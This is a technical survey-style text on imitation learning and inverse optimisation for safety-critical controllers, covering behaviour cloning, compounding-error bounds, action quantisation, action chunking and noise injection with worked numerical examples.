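# Learning from demonstration and inverse optimisation for safety-critical control

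## Controllers, demonstrations and the meaning of safety

Learning from demonstration, which many papers call imitation learning, builds a controller from recordings of someone or something that already does the job. A controller is the rule, usually a program, that sets how hard a machine steers, brakes or pushes from moment to moment. Engineers traditionally derive that rule from a model of the machine and a statement of what it should achieve. With demonstrations, they record a *demonstrator*, which may be a person or another program, and an algorithm infers the rule, the aim behind it, or the limits the demonstrator kept to. Most papers call the demonstrator an "expert", which assumes skill it may not have. Inferring aims and limits is also part of inverse optimisation, the study of how to infer a problem from observed solutions to it. Engineers apply these methods to cars, surgical robots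 and industrial arms, where a bad controller can injure somebody. These applications are difficult because a recording of good behaviour covers only the situations that arose during recording.

### The language of control

Control engineers describe a machine by its *state* x, the list of numbers that fixes, together with whatever the controller does next, how the machine will move. For a small race car that Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use as an example, the state has five entries: two for position, then heading, speed and rate of turn. The controller chooses the *action* u, which for this car is a pair of accelerations, one along the direction of travel and one that changes the rate of turn. The *dynamics* are the function f that gives the next state:

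x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

where t counts time steps. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, add a third argument for disturbances such as wind. A *policy* π maps the state to an action, u(t) = π(x(t)). It is a *feedback* policy because the action depends on where the machine has actually got to, whereas an open-loop controller plays out a schedule regardless. Often the sensors reveal only part of the state, and then the policy has to make do with the measurements.

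A system with a single number for its state is enough to show most of what goes right and wrong:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the deviation from the engineer's desired resting point, such as a car's offset from the middle of its lane. Without control, the deviation grows by a fifth at every step, so an offset of 0.1 reaches 0.62 after ten steps. The demonstrator applies u = −0.7x, which gives x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t). The deviation then halves at every step, and an offset of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.0001 after ten steps.

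This is *stability* in the usual sense. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the state staying close to a desired state or, more strongly, converging to it. With a policy of the form u = −kx, the example becomes x(t+1) = (1.2 − k) x(t), which converges to zero exactly when k lies between 0.2 and 2.2. The demonstrator's k of 0.7 is well inside this range, so a learner that learned 0.6 or 0.8 instead would still have a serviceable controller, though one that learned 0.1 would have an unstable one.

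A *cost* is a number that scores a run, with lower being better. It is typically a sum over time steps of a term such as x² + r u², where r sets how heavily effort u is weighted against deviation x from the target. A *constraint* is an inequality, g(x, u) ≤ 0, that the system must satisfy. For example, the race car must stay on the track and keep its speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second. A controller can trade one part of the cost against another, but it can't trade away a constraint. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) draws the same distinction in moral terms: objectives express what people value, while hard constraints represent needs whose violation could do irreparable damage.

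A state that satisfies the constraints can still be unsafe, because the system may be unable to avoid violating them later. Suppose that in the one-number example something breaks when x goes beyond 4 in either direction, and that the actuator can push no harder than 0.7. If x starts at 3.8, it is within the limit, but even if the controller applies the full 0.7 at every step, x moves to 3.86, then 3.93, then 4.02, so no policy could prevent the failure. At x = 3.5, a full push exactly cancels the growth (1.2 × 3.5 − 0.7 = 3.5), so the system can stay within the limit forever only if it starts between −3.5 and 3.5.

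That interval is a *safe set*. Wang and colleagues define one as a set of states, all allowed by the constraints, such that from each state some choice of actions keeps the system in the set. If the system can be kept there forever, the set is *control invariant*. They call a set *forward invariant* if one particular policy never leaves it, a distinction that matters a good deal for learned controllers. The interval from −3.5 to 3.5 is control invariant whichever policy controls the machine. It is forward invariant under the demonstrator's policy, even when the demonstrator's pushes hit the limit of 0.7, but under a policy that does nothing, the state leaves the interval from every starting point except zero. Bajcsy and Fisac consider the gap between breaking no rule now and being able to avoid breaking one later the basic problem of safety-critical control. In their example, a car is driving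 fast towards stopped traffic. Speeding up causes no immediate collision, but afterwards even full braking may not prevent one.

A controller can be stable without being safe, and the reverse is also possible. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), a standard reference on certifying safe sets, treats stability as driving the system to a point or set and safety as never leaving a set. For example, a car-following controller could settle at the right gap but touch the car in front on the way there, or it could stay within every limit indefinitely without settling.

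### Worst cases and averages

Wang and colleagues call a system safety-critical when it works close to people or other systems and unsafe behaviour can cause physical harm or other serious consequences. For such a system, an engineer can't rely on evidence of good average behaviour, such as a car usually staying in lane, because the safety requirement concerns the rare occasions when it doesn't.

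Brunke and colleagues grade safety requirements by strength. The strongest grade requires the system to satisfy each constraint at every time step. The middle grade requires it to do so with at least a stated probability. The weakest only encourages compliance, by adding a penalty to the cost function or by capping the expected total of violations over a run. If the probability in the middle grade applies to each step separately, the guarantee over a whole run is much weaker. With a 99% chance of compliance per step and independent failures, a run of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of being free of violations, and a controller that acts ten times a second completes those steps in ten seconds.

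Ordinary learning is about averages almost by construction. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, fits a policy to recorded pairs of state and action by standard supervised learning. Tsuji, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics*, write its objective as

J(θ) = E[ ‖π_θ(s) − a‖² ]

which is the mean squared gap between the action a in the recording and the action the policy would choose in the same state s, over all the data; θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy. Take 10,000 recorded pairs from the one-number system. One policy is off by 0.01 on every pair. Another matches the demonstrator exactly on 9,999 of them and is off by 1 on the last. Both score 0.0001. If the small error persists in use, the first policy holds the system within about 0.02 of its target. But suppose the second policy's one lapse falls at x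 = 3.4, where the right action is a full push of −0.7 and the policy applies +0.3. The next state is 4.38, and whatever breaks beyond 4 has broken.

In practice, the recording may well not contain x = 3.4. If a demonstrator starts at x = 1 and halves the deviation each step, six of the ten recorded states lie within 0.1 of the target and none lies beyond 1. Better demonstrators leave fewer recorded states far from the target. A learned policy will not stay within the recorded states, because its small mistakes carry it into states the demonstrator never visited, where those mistakes can grow. This is called compounding error.

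Safety can mean more than satisfying constraints. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists contact force, the energy a robot puts into its surroundings, stability, constraint satisfaction and statistical risk. It also includes whether people find the robot predictable, comfortable to be near and trustworthy. A controller could do well on some of these and badly on others.

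### Where demonstrations come from

The most direct method is to take hold of the robot and move it. In *kinesthetic teaching*, the arm goes slack and a person guides it through the task while its joint sensors record the motion. Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) explain in *How to Train Your Robots?* that the robot's own controller is off during the recording, so the data contain positions but no commands. To recover the actions, the engineer has to replay the motion and compute what the controller would need to do at each step. This works when the arm moves through free space, but when the task involves pressing on something, commanding the recorded position may not produce the recorded force. Li and colleagues trained policies on 100 recordings per method for each of three tasks, all from one person. Hand-guided data gave the best results for opening a drawer and flipping a glass, but not for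 pushing down a pump of hand sanitiser.

*Teleoperation* means driving the robot through a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a second arm that the first one follows. The robot performs every motion during recording, so the demonstrations contain only motions it can perform. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) contrasts this advantage with demonstrations made without a robot. But the interface also affects the data, and Li and colleagues model it as a function from the motion the person intended to the motion recorded. A joystick, for instance, makes straight lines easy, so the recordings contain many of them.

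*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) reports a user study that shows how much the teaching method matters. Eight people taught a robot arm three tasks by hand-guiding, by joystick and by hand gestures. The robot then simply replayed each of the 168 recordings in the scene where it was made.

| Replay success | Picking a peg | Touching a point with a probe | Wrapping a cable |
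|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guiding | 88.0% | 83.0% | 58.1% |
| Joystick | 99.2% | 80.3% | 53.1% |
| Gestures | 92.7% | 72.2% | 48.8% |

No learning took place here, so these failures were in the data before any algorithm was applied. The researchers also judged about 4% of the recordings unsafe, meaning that executing them could damage the robot or the task board. Eight people is a small sample, and most of them were new to at least one of the methods, but novices are the intended users of teaching by demonstration.

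People can also demonstrate with no robot present, using a handheld gripper or a head-mounted camera. *Physical AI* (2026) orders human demonstrations by their distance from actions a robot could execute, with first-person video the furthest away. Such video captures natural behaviour at scale, but it lacks joint positions, gripper signals, touch and any feedback from a robot attempting the motion. Logs of ordinary operation contain the actions themselves. A driving log, for example, records how the driver turned the same steering wheel that the learned controller will turn, although most of the driving it records is uneventful.

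The demonstrator can also be an algorithm. Training a network to imitate a working controller can be better than using the controller directly. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) notes that algorithmic demonstrators are often slow, memory-intensive and hard to fit into real-time systems, whereas a trained network computes its output in a fixed time. A common algorithmic demonstrator is *model predictive control*, which at every step solves an optimisation problem over a short stretch of the future and applies the first action of the solution.

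The demonstrator may also have better sensors than the learner. In *Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) used a model predictive controller with satellite positioning and inertial sensors, together worth more than $6,000, to teach a neural network that received only a camera image and wheel speeds, from sensors costing under $500. The network drove a one-fifth-scale car round a dirt track at about 6 metres per second on average, close to the demonstrator's performance. The cheaper sensors can suffice only if they capture the information the demonstrator acts on, as they evidently did on this fixed track.

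Another advantage of algorithms is that they can be queried repeatedly. With a fixed set of recordings, the learner gets only what the demonstrator happened to do. If the demonstrator is still available, the engineer can run the half-trained policy, see where it ends up, and ask what the demonstrator would have done there. Pan and colleagues call the first arrangement batch imitation learning and the second online imitation learning. An algorithm can answer such a query for any state. People are much worse at it. A driver on a loose surface reacts to the feel of the car, which is missing when they are shown a single camera frame and asked how far they would turn the wheel. Roboticists also speak of online *teaching* when a person operates the robot live. Tsuji and colleagues note that the literature regularly confuses this with online learning, although a teleoperated recording can end up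 in a fixed dataset.

### Actions, cost or constraints

One recording of the demonstrator controlling the one-number system from x = 1 supports three kinds of learning. To learn the *actions*, a learner divides u by x in each recorded pair and gets −0.7 every time, which gives the policy u = −0.7x. To learn the *cost*, it finds the effort weight r that would make −0.7 the best possible choice. This is called inverse optimal control, or inverse reinforcement learning in the machine-learning literature. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe the contrast between these two as one between how the demonstrator acts and why. Learning the cost may be more useful when the machine changes, because with heavier dynamics −0.7 is no longer right, but the same balance between accuracy and effort might be. To learn the *constraints*, a learner looks for what the demonstrator avoided. In this recording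 x never exceeds 1, though the true limit is 4, which suggests how hard it is to tell a boundary from a place the demonstrator had no reason to go.

Engineers want to learn from demonstrations partly because objectives are hard to write by hand. Vanc and colleagues remark that many tasks are easier to show than to put into code, such as wrapping a cable round a fixture. The other main reason is that reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, and Tsuji and colleagues observe that its exploration tends to go beyond safety limits. On Pan and colleagues' car, a single poor decision could mean weeks of repairs. Demonstrations let the learner skip most of the trial and error, but some risk remains because in online imitation a half-trained policy drives the real vehicle. To prevent high-speed crashes, Pan and colleagues' car carried a separate safety module with priority over both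 the demonstrator and the learner.

Another hope is that a machine taught by people will behave as people expect. A car that brakes where most drivers would is easier for the driver behind to predict, and Zhang and colleagues list predictability among the things that make a robot feel safe. The hope is reasonable for situations like those in the recordings, but much less so elsewhere, and a faithful copy also reproduces the demonstrator's bad habits. Zhang and colleagues left imitation learning out of their survey of safe learning on the ground that it aims to replicate behaviour rather than to manage safety. That seems right for behaviour cloning, but less obviously so for methods that try to recover the constraints themselves.

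## Copying actions and the growth of small errors

To apply behaviour cloning, an engineer records the demonstrator and picks a family of policies, such as neural networks of a certain size. An optimiser searches the family for the policy with the lowest *loss*, a score such as the mean squared difference between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. The engineer then lets that policy control the machine.

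An early example is ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a version trained on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead. On new simulated roads, the network's choice from a scale of 45 curves was within two places of the right one about 90% of the time. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second.

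In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network on a human's driving instead of on simulated roads. The input was the camera image, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, and the target was the person's steering direction at that moment. Training took about five minutes, while the person drove at about 4 miles per hour. Afterwards the network could steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road it had not seen in training.

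A driver who keeps to the middle of the road never has to steer back to it, so the recording contains no examples of recovery. Pomerleau had warned of this in the first paper. He shifted each image sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each shift. The network learned to recover from these calculated examples because the driver had never demonstrated how.

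### Error on the recording and error in use

Training reduces one kind of error, and the machine's behaviour depends on another. Write π* for the demonstrator's policy and π̂ for the learned one. The *error on the demonstrator's states* is

Σ E*[ ‖π̂(x(t)) − π*(x(t))‖ ]

where the sum runs over the H steps of a run (H is the *horizon*) and E* averages over runs in which the demonstrator is in control. The *execution error* is the expected cost of a run under π̂ minus the expected cost of a run under π*. Keeping some recordings back for testing gives a fair estimate of the first error but not of the second, because the test recordings also contain only the demonstrator's states.

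A policy can have zero error on the demonstrator's states and still let small deviations grow in use. If a demonstrator always keeps the system x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) at x = 0, every recorded pair is (0, 0), and the policy u = −kx fits the data perfectly for any k, including k = 0. If the optimiser happens to return u = 0, any deviation grows about 38-fold in 20 steps. A bump that moves the system to 0.1 then leaves it at 3.8, outside the safe set from −3.5 to 3.5.

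Suppose a learner has found the right feedback, −0.7x, but adds a constant error e to every action. The system becomes x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e, which drifts from zero towards x = 2e but never beyond it. With weaker feedback of −0.25x, the same error would lead to a drift of 20e. The drift therefore depends on how the learned policy responds to deviations as well as on the size of the action error, and recordings made at x = 0 contain no information about that response.

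### Discrete actions and the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon. The argument is easiest when an action is simply right or wrong, like a choice between left and right. Suppose that on the demonstrator's states the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the learner passes through the same states as the demonstrator, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. After that the learner may be in states that the data did not cover, and in the worst case every step from t onwards costs 1. Adding up over t gives

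excess cost ≤ ε [H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = ε H(H + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5 for a run of 100 steps and about 20 for a run of 200. If a mistake on one step had no effect on later ones, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

If one wrong turn puts a car in a roadside ditch for the rest of the run, its total cost can come close to this bound. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell proved that no tighter bound on total cost in terms of per-step error is possible for behaviour cloning in general.

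Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, find that the pessimism came partly from how errors were counted. They study training with the *log-loss*, which is log(1/p) for each demonstrated action to which the policy gives probability p. Minimising the total loss selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. They then bound the chance that the learner and demonstrator disagree anywhere in a run. This chance is the same whichever of them is in control, because they visit the same states until they first disagree.

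For a deterministic demonstrator and n recorded runs, the chance that the learned policy disagrees with the demonstrator at some point in a run is of order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies in the family. The excess cost is at most this chance times the largest possible cost of a run. If each step costs up to 1, a run of H steps costs at most H, so the bound on the excess grows in proportion to H. The older analysis used log|Π|/n as a bound on the error per step and multiplied it by H².

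The result requires the policy family Π to contain the demonstrator's policy and to use one set of parameters for every time step, as virtually all practical work does. With separate parameters for each step, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the demonstrator acts partly at random, in that the learner may need a number of recordings proportional to H². Foster and colleagues tested the prediction for deterministic demonstrators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that longer runs were not worth more. The learner's shortfall did not grow with the length of the runs.

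The intermediate step may be more useful to a safety engineer than the final bound. If the demonstrator never breaks a constraint, the learner can break one only in a run where the two disagree, so the chance of a violation over a whole run is at most the chance of any disagreement. This works only if the learner can match the demonstrator's actions exactly.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, so a learner will hardly ever match it exactly, and 3.001 degrees instead of 3 counts as a disagreement even if the difference is harmless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can estimate a smooth function from n noiseless samples with an error of about 1/n and still disagree with it essentially everywhere, so the discrete analysis gives no useful bound. They prove that this gap is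 serious even under assumptions that mostly sound favourable.

The learner receives only n recorded runs, so it can't try actions on the machine or ask the demonstrator questions. It doesn't know the dynamics f. The demonstrator is deterministic, and the outputs of both its policy and the dynamics change smoothly with the state, without jumps or sharp bends. The recordings contain no noise.

The system is also stable in a strong sense, which Simchowitz and colleagues call exponential incremental stability. Take two runs of the same system that start in different states, x(1) and x′(1), and receive different actions. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that

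‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + Σ C ρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

where the sum runs over the steps k up to t. In words, the effect of any past difference fades geometrically. This must hold both for the machine on its own and for the machine under the demonstrator's control. The one-number system passes the second test, with ρ = 0.5, but fails the first.

The last premise is that the learned policy is smooth and memoryless, meaning that its action depends only on the current state, and that any random noise it adds has the same distribution in every state. Many ordinary neural-network controllers meet these conditions.

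Under these assumptions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the demonstrator's states to order εₙ, which shrinks as the number of recordings grows. But for every learner of the permitted kind, at least one problem in the family produces an execution error over H steps of at least a constant times 1.05^H εₙ, up to a ceiling set by the smoothness of the learned policy. The factor 1.05^H is only 2.7 at 20 steps, but it is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The probability of these large errors does not shrink as data accumulate. The bound doesn't depend on how the learner uses the recordings, so it also covers inverse reinforcement learning, provided that the learner has no further contact with the machine.

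### Two systems with identical recordings

The proof rests on a pair of systems. Each has a state of two numbers, y and z, and two actions, v and w, which add directly to them. For one setting of the construction's free parameter, the pair looks like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next y | 1.4y + 0.6z + v | −0.9y + 0.6z + v |
| Next z | −0.6y + 0.2z + w | 0.2z + w |
| Demonstrator's v | −1.4y − 0.6z | 0.9y − 0.6z |
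| Demonstrator's w | 0.6y | 0 |

Both systems are stable without control input. In one step, each demonstrator sends y to zero and reduces z to a fifth of its value. If every recording starts with y = 0, then in both systems y stays at zero, z shrinks at the same rate, and the demonstrator applies v = −0.6z and w = 0. The recordings are identical, so the learner cannot determine which system it will control.

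The data determine how to respond to z, but the learner must also choose how to respond when y is not zero. Near the target, a smooth policy is approximately linear, so we can write v = ay − 0.6z. Each step then multiplies y by 1.4 + a in system A and by a − 0.9 in system B. For y to shrink, a must lie between −2.4 and −0.4 in system A and between −0.1 and 1.9 in system B. No value satisfies both conditions. The value that minimises the worse of the two growth rates is a = −0.25, which makes the deviation grow by 15% a step in either system, or 16-fold in 20 steps.

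Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it contradicts the recorded v = −0.6z, and in system A that recorded action causes the problem. Without control, a positive y pushes z down, and the negative z then pulls y back. The demonstrator's −0.6z term cancels this pull, and its −1.4y term corrects y instead. Since y is always zero in the recordings, they show only the −0.6z term. A learner that copies this term removes the system's own correction of y without reliably replacing it.

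To move y away from zero, the full construction starts half the runs in a distant region where the correct action follows a curved function that the learner can estimate only to within about εₙ. After one step, y is off by about εₙ, and from then on the error multiplies.

Simchowitz and colleagues also tried standard methods on the stable construction. As they trained an ordinary network, its error on held-out recordings fell, but it controlled the system less well. Over long runs, random actions did better than the network, because their effects die away on a stable system. An engineer who chose among versions of this network by their held-out error would have picked a worse controller.

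If the machine is unstable without control, the argument holds even without restrictions on the learned policy. Simchowitz and colleagues construct smooth problems that the demonstrator stabilises completely, but in which any method that learns only from recordings can have an execution error of at least a constant times 2^H εₙ, until the error reaches a fixed size. This holds even if the learned policy uses memory, randomness or abrupt switching. Over twenty steps, the factor 2^H is about a million.

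The theorem describes a worst case over a family of systems, and its construction needs a fairly large state, with at least 43 variables for a horizon of 100. A particular car or drone may be nothing like these systems. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee based only on recordings, smoothness and the demonstrator's ability to stabilise the machine.

### Which premises can be denied

The premise that the learner knows nothing about the dynamics is the easiest to dispute, since engineers usually have some model of their machine. Engineers who know f can restrict the search to policies that stabilise it. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the execution error is then at most a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrator's states, whatever the horizon. For the one-number system with feedback of −0.7x, their formula gives a multiple of 5.4. Even with the demonstrator who never leaves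 x = 0, an engineer who knows the factor 1.2 can rule out u = 0 and require a k between 0.2 and 2.2.

The search may take a lot of computation for a complicated machine. With an approximate model, the policy has to stabilise every system consistent with that model. If those systems include both A and B, no smooth memoryless policy that agrees with the recordings can stabilise them all.

Better data can also avoid this problem, which depends on recordings in which y is always zero. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for smooth policies, plain behaviour cloning works even on an unstable machine if three conditions hold: the demonstrator's states spread smoothly over a region at each step after the first, its control makes the system incrementally stable, and the training error is already small. The bound on execution error then grows only in proportion to the horizon, apart from a term for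 states near the edge of the region. Good demonstrators tend not to supply such data because they stay close to the target, which is one reason to inject noise into their actions during recording.

The engineer can also give up the smooth, memoryless policy. Suppose a learner knows that, without control, each step multiplies the deviation x by either 1.2 or −1.2, but not which. Any rule u = kx makes the deviation grow in at least one of the two cases. A policy with memory can determine the sign from two successive states and cancel the deviation on the next step. A policy that alternates between −1.2x and +1.2x also brings the deviation to zero within two steps, although if the first action has the wrong sign, it multiplies the deviation by 2.4 before the second action cancels it.

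Choosing between −1.2x and +1.2x by coin toss also keeps the average cost moderate, provided the cost of each step is capped, because each toss has an even chance of ending the deviation for good. But starting from 0.1, five unlucky tosses in a row carry the system past the breaking point of 4 in one run out of 32, if the actuator is strong enough to produce the chosen actions. A policy can therefore escape the lower bound on average cost and still be unacceptable under a hard constraint.

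In the experiments, *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by refining random noise in stages, did better than the plain network. Action chunking, which commits the machine to several actions at a time, improved them further. People usually justify these methods by noting that human demonstrators do the same task in different ways. Here the demonstrator always did the task the same way, so the benefit must have come from something else.

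### Rounding actions into tokens

Many recent robot controllers use the architecture of language models, which choose the next symbol, or *token*, from a finite list. Each continuous action therefore has to be rounded to an entry in such a list, which is called *quantisation*. The learner can then again match the demonstrator's action exactly, so the log-loss analysis applies. However, rounding introduces an error, ε_q, that more data cannot remove.

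Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, worked out when this error compounds. For a demonstrator that acts partly at random, they bound the excess cost by a quantity of order

H √(log|Π|/n) + H² ε_q

so the rounding error grows with the square of the horizon, not exponentially. The bound depends on stability: small differences between two sequences of actions must lead to small differences in the state. If they don't, the bound can become arbitrarily large. It also requires the learned policy to give nearly the same probabilities to the tokens in any two neighbouring states.

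A deterministic policy can meet the strict form of this smoothness condition only if its action is constant, because otherwise it switches abruptly from one token to the next at some point. Cao and Xie therefore use a looser version that ignores jumps below a set size. Equal-width bins satisfy this version when the demonstrator is smooth, because they limit the rounding error of every action.

Quantisers learned from data may fail the test because training typically controls only their average error. Cao and Xie construct a stable system with a smooth demonstrator on which a learned quantiser has a tiny average rounding error. The policy built on it still loses a constant amount per step, even with unlimited data, because rounding moves the machine into states that the demonstrator rarely visited, where the quantiser may be badly wrong.

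This polynomial bound and the exponential one both hold on stable systems. How strongly a deterministic demonstrator reacts to the state explains why the two are compatible. Suppose that actions which differ by at most d can shift the state by at most c·d. With equal bins, Cao and Xie's bound is then informative only if the demonstrator's action changes by less than about 1/c per unit of state. Feedback this weak cannot destabilise any system with the same c. Systems A and B do not meet this condition, because each one's demonstrator would destabilise the other.

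The one-number system is not stable in Cao and Xie's sense either, since the factor 1.2 magnifies any difference between two sequences of actions. Rounding is still fairly harmless as long as the policy keeps measuring the state. If the engineer rounds −0.7x to the nearest 0.1, the action error is at most 0.05, and by the earlier 2e calculation the deviation stays within 0.1. It doesn't settle at zero, because within about 0.07 of the target the rounded action is zero and the deviation grows again.

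For policies that are not smooth, Cao and Xie propose a method that does not use this feedback. The learner also fits a model of the machine, runs the policy in that model, and then applies the resulting actions to the real machine without observing its state. On a stable system, rounding then adds only about H ε_q, which matches the lower bound they prove. But on the one-number system, a rounding error of 0.05 in the first action would grow to about 1.9 over the next 20 steps because nothing would correct it.

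## Ways to stop errors from growing

Robot-learning engineers often use *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state and outputs the next ℓ actions, and the machine executes all of them before the policy observes again. This can keep errors small on a machine that is stable without control. On the one-number system, executing planned actions without observing the state let a small error grow, because nothing in that system makes errors fade.

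### Action chunking

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove a condition under which chunking works. The condition relies on exponential incremental stability, which Simchowitz and colleagues also assumed. In a system with this property, the effect of any past difference is at first limited to C times its size, and this limit shrinks by the factor ρ at every step. The system x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t) has this property exactly when a lies strictly between −1 and 1, with C = 1 and ρ = |a| (or any small ρ if a is zero). A machine is stable in open loop if it has the property on its own. It is stable in closed loop under a policy π if the system x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)) + u(t)) has the property, where u(t) is now the error added to the policy's action.

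In the theorem, the learner chooses a policy π̂ together with a model f̂ of the machine. It produces a chunk by running π̂ in the model from the current state and writing down the actions. The real machine must be incrementally stable in open loop, the policy must stabilise its own model, and its actions must change at most L times as fast as the state. The chunk must also be longer than

log(poly(L, C)) / log(1/ρ)

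where poly(L, C) is a polynomial in the two constants. Then the squared deviation from the demonstrator's run, summed over all steps, is at most a fixed multiple of the squared error on the demonstrator's states, however long the run.

The model does not have to resemble the real machine. Systems A and B from the previous section, whose recordings are identical, illustrate this. Suppose the machine is A, but the learner has guessed B's dynamics and demonstrator. If the policy observes the state at every step, it applies v = 0.9y − 0.6z and w = 0. A deviation in y then grows 2.3-fold per step, or 17 million-fold in 20 steps.

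With chunks of 20 actions, the policy makes this wrong correction only once per chunk. In its model, the correction removes y completely, so the other 19 actions make no further correction and the machine's own stability shrinks y. Over the chunk, y first rises to about 3.1 times its starting value, then falls to 38% of it. With chunks shorter than 15 steps, y would end up larger than it began. An engineer with a hard limit on y would have to allow for the peak.

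Zhang and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated robot arm doing a precision task called tool-hang. The demonstrator was a trained network that always gave the same action in the same state, and the learner saw the full state. This ruled out two common explanations for why chunking helps: hidden information and demonstrators who do the task in several ways. Executing longer chunks raised the success rate sharply up to a point, after which it fell. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action helped much less. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with no stabilising low-level controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

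For example, in the one-number system, a disturbance of 0.1 at the start of an eight-step chunk grows to 0.43 before the policy observes it. The demonstrator's feedback would have shrunk it to 0.0004 over the same eight steps.

Robot arms often meet the stability condition because the policy sends target positions and a fast low-level controller steers the joints towards them. The objects an arm handles may not meet it. Zhang and colleagues describe these objects as "at worst marginally stable" in their summary of the work, meaning that ρ can equal 1. An object pushed 1 cm too far then stays 1 cm too far. The theorem does not cover ρ = 1, because the required chunk length grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

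*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) measured the condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal added an error of realistic size to one action, replayed the rest of the sequence unchanged, and fitted the rate at which the original and altered runs separated or converged. In most states the rate was too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the others, growth was more common than decay. Letting the policy observe and replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. Although these results come from one researcher's simulations and an unclassified state may be harmless, they make it hard to assume that the theorem explains why chunking succeeds on ordinary tasks.

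Two other papers offer different explanations. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) attributes most of the benefit of chunking to demonstrators whose actions depend on the past and not only the current state, such as a person who pauses before a grasp. A policy given only the current state can't reproduce the pause, but a chunk can contain it. Compounding errors also mattered in its experiments, though much less. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that a policy trained to act on delayed observations often does as well as a chunked one. If either is right, an engineer may get much of the benefit without ignoring new observations for long stretches. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* recommends policies that use a longer history and react at every step.

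A policy doesn't respond to new observations while it executes a chunk of actions, which is dangerous when something moves unexpectedly. At 20 actions per second, a chunk of 32 lasts 1.6 seconds, long enough for a hand moving at 1 metre per second to travel 1.6 metres. During the chunk, the low-level controller only gets feedback about the robot's own joints, so it keeps pushing towards the planned positions even if somebody's arm is in the way. A chunked policy used near people therefore needs a separate, faster component that can interrupt it.

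### Noise injection

If the machine is unstable without control, changing the learning method is not enough, because Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound then covers every method that learns only from the demonstrator's normal runs. The engineer has to change the recordings. In *noise injection*, software adds a random disturbance to each action just before the machine executes it, but stores the action that the demonstrator intended:

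executed: π\*(x(t)) + σ z(t)

recorded: π\*(x(t))

Here z is a random vector of length at most 1, and σ sets the noise level.

In the earlier example, the demonstrator always keeps the one-number system at x = 0, so every recorded pair is (0, 0) and any feedback −kx fits. With added noise of up to 0.1, the first disturbance might move the system to 0.06. The demonstrator then responds with −0.042, and dividing the response by the state gives −0.7, so one noisy step is enough to find the gain. Under this noise, the state typically stays within about 0.07 of the target and never goes beyond 0.2.

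Storing the intended action matters because a learner given the executed action would have to average out the noise, and after 100 pairs its estimate of 0.7 would still typically be off by about 0.09. Noise would also make it possible to distinguish systems A and B, since it moves y away from zero and the two demonstrators respond to y differently.

Zhang and colleagues' second theorem makes this general. The learner trains on an equal mixture of clean and noisy runs. The machine can be unstable on its own, but under the demonstrator's control it must be incrementally stable. The dynamics, the demonstrator's policy and the learned policy must all be smooth, and σ must stay below a ceiling that depends on how sharply they curve. Then, over H steps,

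squared deviation from the demonstrator's run ≤ constant × (H / σ²) × squared error on the mixture

so the bound grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. The factor 1/σ² reflects how much a noisy run reveals. If the recorded actions in the one-number example contained small random errors of their own, doubling σ would double the spread of the states and halve the uncertainty about k.

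The noise and the policy's mistakes both enter the machine through the actions, so the noise spreads the data most in the directions where mistakes would grow most. It therefore does not have to push the state in every possible direction.

Training also requires clean runs, because noisy ones can miss the demonstrator's normal path. Suppose a demonstrator returns a system with many state variables to zero in a single step. With noise, each step ends at a random point, and in many dimensions almost none of these points are close to zero. A policy could match every noisy recording perfectly and still act wrongly at zero, where the demonstrator normally rests.

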